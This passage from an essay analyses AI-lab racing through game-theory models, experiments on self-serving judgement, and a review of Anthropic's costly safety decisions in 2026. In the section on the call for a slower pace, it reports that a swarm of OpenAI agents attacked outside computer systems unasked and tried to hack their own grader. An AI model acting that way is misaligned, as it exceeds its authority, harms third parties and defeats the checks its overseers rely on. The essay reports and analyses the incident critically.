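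The 69 months is a result of the model, but depends on those inputs and on safety research continuing to make progress year after year. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed. The common rule in the table is also close to a halt in capability research, which may be more than any government would impose. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the period lasts 30 months and the risk is still 47%.

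I find the absence of public spirit from the table most telling. The common rule maximises the labs' own joint profits, so even entirely selfish labs would be better off under it.

### What one lab can achieve by slowing down

A lab that also cared about everyone else would have more to lose in a catastrophe, so the prize would matter less to it and it would go slower. Gan calculates what happens when one of the three labs slows down and the other two respond in their own interest.

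| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if all three follow the same limit | Share of the common limit's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, Gan's formulas put the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize at about 1%, down from a third. Accepting such a sacrifice would be very strong evidence of sincerity, but the world would still face a 57% chance of catastrophe.

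A fall from 75% to 57% still matters, though it is small compared with what a common rule could achieve. Most of the fall comes from the restrained lab no longer adding its own danger, since the risk would have dropped to about 61% even if the rivals had carried on at 50%. That figure assumes that each lab contributes a third of the danger at equal speed. If the rivals were more dangerous to begin with, the careful lab's restraint would achieve less.

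The result also assumes that each lab chooses one speed and keeps it. A lab in this model can't offer to slow down if the others do, or speed up again if they refuse. Its example also can't persuade a government to act. The table is therefore good evidence that a quiet, unconditional slowdown would achieve little, but weaker evidence against a public, conditional offer.

### When rivals can respond

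*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Each can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as that firm gets further above the safe level.

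Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, situations in which neither firm could do better by changing its own behaviour. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms slow down so that safety work can keep up. At levels in between, two firms with the same motives and information might race or show restraint, depending on what each expects of the other.

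Sincerity helps here, but it would not be enough in every case. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit. They note that firms that also counted society's losses could sustain restraint more easily. In the middle range, though, a sincere firm may still race if it expects its rival to. And because the level of danger matters so much, a firm that sincerely but wrongly believes the danger is low may race when a cynical firm that fears the danger more would stop.

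*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This could happen, for example, if a lab expects somebody to build the dangerous system whatever it does. The lab then thinks the catastrophe is equally likely whether it races or not, so making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change its decision. Fear slows a lab only if the lab thinks its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely.

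The models also differ on whether openness reduces risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams at an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability and 67% if both teams know both. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can't use the information to check whether a rival is keeping a bargain. Real labs can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether labs should disclose what their unreleased models can do.

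### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

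The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no limit on how fast labs develop AI. Gan concludes that, in the model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres on the same occasion, so the government wasn't trying to slow the race either.

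The audits could still reduce risk by making labs work harder on safety. In a generous case, Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs use some of the extra safety as a reason to race faster. That risk is slightly lower than when one lab almost gives up capability research, but much higher than the 4.1% that would result from the same safety share under a common rule on speed.

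Gan doesn't try to measure how well the audits would work. Audits might also help in a way this model can't capture, by letting rivals see how capable each lab's unreleased models are. On Fudenberg and Koh's account, that would make restraint easier to sustain. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in anyone's interest, including the likely winner's. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The paper mainly argues against the view that the United States should race China to AGI, but much of its argument also applies to companies.

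A supporter of racing might have these payoffs in mind for two developers. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing makes catastrophes more likely, so the payoff when both race should be lowered to 1. This change alone doesn't remove the incentive to race, because each developer still does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races.

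The case against racing also needs other arguments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain lasting dominance, since rivals might steal its model or sabotage its data centres. They also think that a country shouldn't treat its opponent's choice to race as fixed, because it can influence that choice through cooperation or deterrence. They are unsure what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race. It should hold back if mutual racing were worse than letting the opponent win. They mention this possibility, since extinction may be much worse than an adversary's victory, but set it aside. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, it would mean that enmity should be well below 1.

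Their argument about safety research bears more directly on Anthropic, which builds frontier models partly to study them. They accept that better models can help safety researchers. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before the next one replaces it, so even a lab at the frontier may have too little time to study its models. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if the lab can't risk stopping when a model fails.

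Anthropic could reply that time is short whether or not it takes part. That reply is fair if rivals would go just as fast without Anthropic, but it fails to the extent that Anthropic's progress speeds them up.

### What a race to the top would need

Amodei's Race to the Top rejects the assumption at the bottom of Armstrong and colleagues' model, that precautions only slow a team down. If good practices attract good researchers, a precaution earns back some of what it costs. Let k be the fraction it earns back for any team that adopts it. The winner's safety becomes

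Δ / (e × (1 − k)), up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety was 0.2. If precautions win back half the progress they sacrifice, safety rises to 0.4. If they win back 80%, it reaches 1. So the Race to the Top is coherent, and it would work even on rivals who care nothing for safety, but it needs a large k, and k will differ from one precaution to another. Publishing a risk report takes little time and may impress recruits. Delaying a model for six months sets a lab back much further, and some recruits would rather work for a lab that didn't wait. The mechanism is likely to be weakest for the precautions that slow development the most.

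Recruits also have to be able to recognise good practice. If they reward a company for publishing a document but can't tell whether the company follows it, rivals will copy the document.

A careful lab that enters the race could do good by taking the lead from a less careful one, even if nobody copied it. Suppose again that a lone rival would run a 10% risk and the careful lab a 4% risk. If each has an even chance of arriving first, the rival's risk could rise to 16% before the careful lab's presence did any net harm. If the careful lab has only a one-in-five chance, the limit is 11.5%. This is the best argument for trying to lead rather than just keep up. But a strong lab also puts the most pressure on its rivals, so improving its chance of winning raises the limit and also makes rivals more likely to exceed it.

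Adding a competitor makes the race more dangerous in most of the models. In Gan's, adding a third lab raises the risk from 53% to 75%. Gan reports that *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, also finds that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. But Gan's labs are identical, so the comparison includes the extra competition from a newcomer without any extra care it might take. The comparison also wouldn't apply if Anthropic had taken a place at the frontier that another company would otherwise have filled.

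Good practices would also have to reach the companies that take safety least seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A company run by such people has little reason to compete for recruits who care about safety.

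### Copying and acceleration since 2023

The best evidence of copying is the spread of published safety frameworks. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI released a draft the same month.

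The Race to the Top predicts this order of events, and Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but probably not all of it. The British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the companies at Seoul were making a promise to governments. Some of them might have written similar documents if Anthropic had never existed.

The frameworks have also become less demanding in one respect. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Both changes make sense in a race, where a promise to stop alone puts a lab at a disadvantage and, if Gan is right, achieves only part of what a common rule would. But the provisions most likely to slow a lab down now depend on what other labs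 do.

Developers can adopt promises faster than they act on them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI never delivered the 20% of computing power it had promised to its team working on the control of superhuman AI. The company disbanded the team in 2024.

Acceleration is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic in it. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but hasn't said by how much. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and companies also had to slow the growth in capabilities. The Race to the Top may have improved safety practices, but after years of it, AI was still not advancing at a pace Amodei considered safe.

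Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay, and that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. An equal slowdown would let the company keep its lead, so proposing one is weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices, though such a slowdown may still be the right policy. The leader gives up more under Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing. It pauses after going a limited distance beyond what is safe, while the follower keeps racing and may catch up.

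## Experiments on competition and self-serving judgement

In race models, developers calculate their best move. Real people might hold back out of principle or rush unnecessarily. Researchers have tested this by having people, and later language models, compete in a simple race in which caution slows competitors down. Older experiments on lawsuits and good deeds bear on another worry, that well-meaning people can misjudge questions in which they have a stake. Hardly any of the participants resembled the head of an AI company, so applying the results to one requires some argument.

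### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if they chose differently, 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one.

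Unsafe moves could backfire on the player who made them. Anyone who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, with a probability of

maximum risk × the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for a race of the expected length of nine rounds.

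| Maximum risk | Each player, if both always play Safe | Each player, if both always play Unsafe | A player who makes one Unsafe move against a rival who makes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a 10% risk, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so choosing Unsafe is hardly reckless. At a 90% risk, players who both always choose Unsafe lose almost everything they could have earned, yet a player who chooses Unsafe just once still beats a rival who never does.

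The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

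The researchers added the 10% group later, and in a simple comparison it played Unsafe more often than the other two groups. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the groups played at different times. The difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other factors.

### Responding to the rival

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe right after their opponent did. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move. When they used the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play overall, the result was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

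The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was barely significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern was reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect, because each move depends on everything that came before it.

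If players really do respond to their opponents, a founder who sincerely prefers caution at first might still match a rival who cuts corners, because caution has become a greater disadvantage. Players' attitudes to risk poorly predicted how they played, so outsiders may also learn less than they expect from a leader's temperament.

But appetite for risk is different from concern for others, since someone might gamble freely with their own money and be very careful with other people's lives. Nobody measured the players' concern for others, and the game gave them little chance to show it. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The stakes were also small, as participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. They would have lost little money by acting on principle, but they also had little reason to do so.

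Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increased Unsafe play. A better test of sincerity would measure people's concern for others first and make setbacks hurt a third party, such as a charity. It would then compare people who had a rival with people who developed alone.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, tested seven language models in the same game and added races with three to five players. It found no common strategy among the models. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to being behind. Adding players did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe choices.

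The experiments also tested whether the models understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected earnings. Giving it the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels it used for its answers, could change its later moves even though the rules stayed the same.

Pham and colleagues' results with models raise a doubt about the human experiment. We can infer what a player wanted from an Unsafe move only if the player understood what it would do. The human players had to pass a comprehension test, but some may not have realised how little they stood to lose from a single Unsafe move, even at a maximum risk of 90%. That might help explain why the 60% and 90% groups behaved so similarly. The results show very little about how a chief executive would behave, and Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for people.

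### Two sides of the same lawsuit

A sincere leader can also go wrong by misjudging the danger, even before any rival acts. This could happen through motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that serves their interests while believing they are judging fairly. Economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied it using a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000.

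Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant, and both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony. They then predicted how much a real judge, who had read the same material, had awarded the plaintiff. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that participants in a 1995 version earned a $1 bonus if their prediction was within $5,000 of the judge's award. They also bargained over a settlement with $10 of real money. Some learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only just before the bargaining. Those who learned their side late showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily.

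Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the experiment again with 98 business students, who bargained for points towards a course grade and earned a reward for accurate predictions. On average, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, although both had read the same pages. This was a large gap, given that the judge had actually awarded $30,560. Although each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

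Almost half of the pairs also listed the weaknesses in their own case before predicting. In those pairs the gap was only $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 4% failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier experiments. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people weighing information selectively. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, found support for this when they repeated the 1995 experiment. People who knew their side before reading settled less often, and the self-serving way they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the difference. But the effect on settlement was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner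 still consider the replication a success. The evidence for the direction of the bias therefore looks stronger than the evidence for its size.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent self-serving judgement. Babcock and Loewenstein also found self-serving judgements of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, cite earlier research that found the same tendency in practising lawyers. A law review article, *More Than a Feelin'*, describes an experiment on psychologists who assess how dangerous criminal defendants are. Given the same facts, those who believed the prosecution had hired them rated the defendants as more dangerous than those who believed the defence had.

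### From litigants to heads of AI companies

The lawsuit experiments show that people can lean towards a convenient answer even when they want the right one. Participants were rewarded for accurate predictions and had nothing to gain from dishonest ones. So an AI executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe and honestly tries to estimate its likelihood might still underestimate it.

We can only extrapolate how large an AI executive's mistake would be. The students had their role for an afternoon, while an executive has had years to think and can consult experts who disagree. The executive's own life may also depend on being right, which is a much stronger incentive than a dollar. But the executive's wealth, status and years of work may all depend on concluding that the company should continue, and no experiment has measured which incentive has more influence. The students could also compare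 their predictions with a judge's ruling, whereas an executive who underestimates the risk may get no such correction until it is too late.

The timing result suggests sorting an executive's beliefs by whether he formed them before he had a stake in them. Amodei was worried about AI by 2013, before he had a company to defend, much as some participants read the testimony before learning which side they were on. Early judgements might last because, according to Autor's notes, it is easier to read information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate. If so, Amodei's belief that AI is dangerous is less suspect than his belief that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer. He could hardly have formed the second belief without knowing which side he was on, though he may be right about both.

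Anthropic has acknowledged that its work might bias its expectations about AI progress. This is more candid than thinking only one's opponents are biased, as some participants did, but in the experiments general awareness of the bias didn't improve predictions, while listing particular weaknesses did. A risk report is closer to that exercise if a lab's own staff set out the best reasons to think a model is unsafe, and do so before the company decides whether to release it. We don't know whether the exercise works as well for people whose jobs are at stake, and the experiment on psychologists gives some reason to doubt it.

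### Whether a sacrifice leads to laxity

Sacrifices might even make a company less careful later. Psychologists have proposed that people tend to allow themselves a worse act after a good one, which they call moral licensing. If the tendency were strong, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 would be evidence of sincerity and also a reason to worry about what the company did next.

The typical experiment asks some participants to do or recall something good, then compares their later behaviour with that of people who did something neutral. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Blanken and colleagues estimated that the first group behaves worse by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, describes this and other findings as "small but reliable". If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had done or recalled something good would behave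 worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Blanken and colleagues also found that published studies tended to report larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that weak results were less likely to reach a journal. When Kuper and Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method gave an effect of 0.18 and another gave −0.05. The negative figure would mean that people behaved very slightly better after a good act. Ferguson (2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 participants and found licensing reliably only in studies that measured whether people went on to do something bad, rather than whether they did less good.

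Several large attempts to repeat the original experiments have failed. Rotella, Jung and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025). They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared the experiments in which somebody was watching with those in which nobody was. After correction for publication bias, the moral licensing effect was 0.51 when others were watching and −0.01 when they weren't. Many of the failed replications took place online, where people are usually unobserved. Rotella and colleagues think people relax after showing others that they are good, because they can then behave slightly worse without losing their reputation. However, the comparison is between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

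AI companies make their sacrifices in public, so this result gives some reason for concern, though the cost of those sacrifices is a reason for less concern. Donnelly cites a 2012 study by Gneezy and colleagues in which good acts that cost nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led people to keep behaving well. On that evidence, signing a voluntary accord with no penalties is more likely than giving up a product launch to make a company complacent.

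Donnelly also says that researchers have a poor understanding of when people relax and when they stay consistent. The experiments follow individuals for a short time, while a company's decisions involve many people over years. Moral licensing is therefore a poor reason to expect a company to become careless after making a sacrifice. The evidence for self-serving judgement is stronger, and it applies whether or not the company has made one.

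### Bias among the critics

A defender of the labs could fairly object that everyone in this argument has an interest in it. Critics such as Soares and Calvin would find it awkward to conclude that Anthropic had been right. In Babcock and colleagues' experiments, the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions shows that taking a side affected those predictions, but the researchers needed the judge's award to tell which side was further from the truth.

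So a charge of bias can affect how much an outsider should learn from hearing Amodei say that AI can be built safely, but it can't show that he is wrong. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is safe to release. An impartial expert would call it safe 90% of the time if it is safe and 20% of the time if it isn't. If that expert calls it safe, the outsider's estimate should rise to 82%. Suppose instead that a leader with an interest in releasing the model would call it safe 90% of the time if it is safe and 70% of the time if it isn't. The outsider's estimate should then rise from 50% to only 56% if the leader calls the model safe, but fall to 25% if the leader calls it unsafe.

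The same calculation applies in reverse to critics, so an announcement from Soares that a model was safe would be more informative than another warning from him. A company's warning is more informative when it goes against the company's interests, such as when it admits that its own new model failed a test. But a general warning about the power of AI may be good for sales.

There is still a reason to examine the labs' judgement more closely than the critics', whichever side is more biased. A lab's leaders can act on a mistaken estimate by releasing a model, whereas a critic has to persuade somebody else first. If governments began to restrict AI on the critics' advice, the critics' estimates would need the same examination, because needless delay could also do harm, for example by postponing medical treatments.

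## The record of costly safety decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei argued in public about what Anthropic had done over the previous year. Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things that made him wonder what sort of company it was. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

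### Two lists of nine

The argument began over a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to a few congressional offices, and that somebody then leaked to the press. Constantin quotes Calvin, who wrote on 19 October that the company's response to the criticism was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei answered two days later. Mowshowitz sets out both lists.

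| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own team designing chips | Ordinary business, and older than his call for a slower pace |
| It has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude now leads 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends heavily on computing power to speed up its own AI research | The same |
| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
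| It added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that doesn't bind it when it uses models internally | Necessary for flexibility |
| It told Congress that misconfiguration best explained incidents of hacking by Claude | Anthropic could have handled this better |
| It commented, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled this better |
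| It circulated a draft bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled this better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three, all things Anthropic said or wrote, though Mowshowitz reads him as thinking that a company should expect to make some mistakes of this kind. Amodei conceded nothing on Calvin's more serious complaints, which were about what the company builds, how fast it builds it, and which promises it has dropped.

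Three of the decisions on Amodei's own list concern policy. Anthropic helped pass SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulating AI was unpopular, published proposals called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and supported export controls. The company also put strict biology safeguards on its models, held back Mythos, clashed with the US Department of War, refused to sell to companies controlled from China, published long reports on its models' risks, and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei believes these decisions "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list.

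He acknowledged that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz agrees that they were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he suspects that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. A forced decision is poor evidence of motive, however much it costs, because a company that cared nothing for safety would have done the same under the same pressure.

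The nine decisions also reflect different fears. Two of them, supporting export controls and turning away Chinese-controlled customers, are evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't want China to build the most powerful AI and will give up sales to help prevent it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, developers who dread a rival's victory accept a higher risk of disaster to avoid losing, so this fear could make Anthropic go faster.

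While explaining why labs need outside evaluators, Amodei said that Anthropic's published assessments run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He deserves credit for admitting this, but it also means that the length of the reports isn't a good measure of how much they disclose.

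### Biology safeguards

Anthropic's models refuse many requests that might help somebody make a biological weapon, including some from legitimate scientists. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Anthropic loses some business as long as it keeps the safeguards, so they are better evidence of its current motives than a single sacrifice years ago would be.

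They are evidence of concern about misuse, but hardly any evidence of concern about loss of control.

There is some direct evidence that the safeguards work. Amodei said that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biology, and that it had detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. A blocked attempt is much better evidence of reduced risk than a statement of concern. But nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether the person would have succeeded with Claude's help, or whether they then asked another company's model.

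If Anthropic turns away 100 people with bad intentions and 90 of them find a laxer model that is nearly as useful, its safeguards have stopped only 10. If every capable model were equally strict, the same safeguards would help stop nearly all of them. So the benefit depends heavily on what rivals do, and Amodei's account of their sales pitches isn't encouraging. His Race to the Top relies on people rewarding a company for good practices, but here some customers apparently reward its competitors for weaker ones. Recruits may still favor the stricter company, but that advantage would have to make up for the lost customers.

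### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, as Constantin reported, it gave access only to a few organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

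Delaying the general release of a new model is a large sacrifice for a company whose strategy depends on being at the front, so it's good but not conclusive evidence that Anthropic's leaders take cyberattacks seriously. If criminals had used a newly released Claude to break into hospitals, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably angry governments, so even a selfish company might have waited for a while. A company short of computing power might also have struggled to offer a large new model to everybody at once.

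Delaying the sale of a model doesn't have to delay the development of the next one, because the company can still use the unreleased model for its own research. This is why Calvin complained that the compliance framework contained nothing binding on internal use. The four months are therefore better evidence of how Anthropic treats dangerous products than of whether it will slow down its research.

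Of the four decisions examined here, this is probably the one most likely to have reduced risk. The partners could look for flaws in their software before most attackers had a comparable tool. But the advantage didn't last long. In October, about eight months after it first had Mythos, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Partners could have used most of those eight months to prepare, while organisations that had to wait for the public release had about four.

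But time helps defenders only if they use it. To estimate how much the risk fell, one would want to know how many serious flaws the partners fixed and how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found first. Amodei's list gives the cost to Anthropic but not these figures.

### The clash with the Department of War

In February 2026, the Department of War wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well.

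Anthropic could have avoided all this by signing. Its refusal put government revenue at risk and angered an administration with great power over the AI industry. The refusal may have won over some customers and recruits, but few companies would choose a fight with the government for publicity. It is perhaps the strongest evidence on the list that the leaders will keep to a principle under pressure.

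The principle concerned what governments may do with AI. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the military for other purposes, so the dispute isn't evidence that it was reluctant to build powerful systems. The dispute also isn't strong evidence about loss of control, although Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because today's models aren't reliable enough for them.

Whether the refusal made anyone safer depends on what the department did next. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours, and Altman said it contained similar limits. If those limits work, Anthropic's refusal may have helped set a standard that a rival then adopted, as the Race to the Top predicts, but if they don't, the department merely changed supplier. The wording and enforcement of OpenAI's contract are therefore better evidence about the outcome than how much business Anthropic lost.

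### The call for a slower pace

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained why he had come to favour slowing down. He thought the idea made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behaviour from models that were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Two things changed his mind. One was the recent acceleration in AI, which he put down mainly to recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors). The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

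The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that labs first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with employee-like access. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the speed of development, and finally try to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

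His second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

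Anthropic also took some steps alone. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and make the finished model harder to steal. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

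*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But the six-week delay applies to pretraining, and Rojas reported that it doesn't affect the models customers already use.

### What the November delay cost

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot of time to give up when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No incident had prompted the delay. The company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

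One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay might have set the company back very little. Another reader thought an insider would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could check more reliably whether a pause was real, since they might see the original schedule and what the company did with the computers instead.

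Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei made the announcement, 11 days after the company was listed. Share prices move for many reasons, especially in a newly listed company, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently didn't see it as a disaster. By Spence's reasoning, a sacrifice separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if it outweighs the benefit of the reputation it earns. If Amodei expected the announcement to reassure investors, an insincere chief executive could have made it too. Moving 100 skilled people is harder to explain that way, because the company loses their other work for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

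These steps are more relevant to loss of control than the other three decisions, because they concern how Anthropic trains its models and how quickly AI helps build more AI. The security work also addresses misuse, since a thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards.

### What the November delay achieved

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although they think their model slightly understates the effect. The effect is so small because the delay applies only to the pretraining run. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods in the meantime and use them when the run starts.

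The 14-day wait does better in their model. If Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These projections are all highly uncertain.

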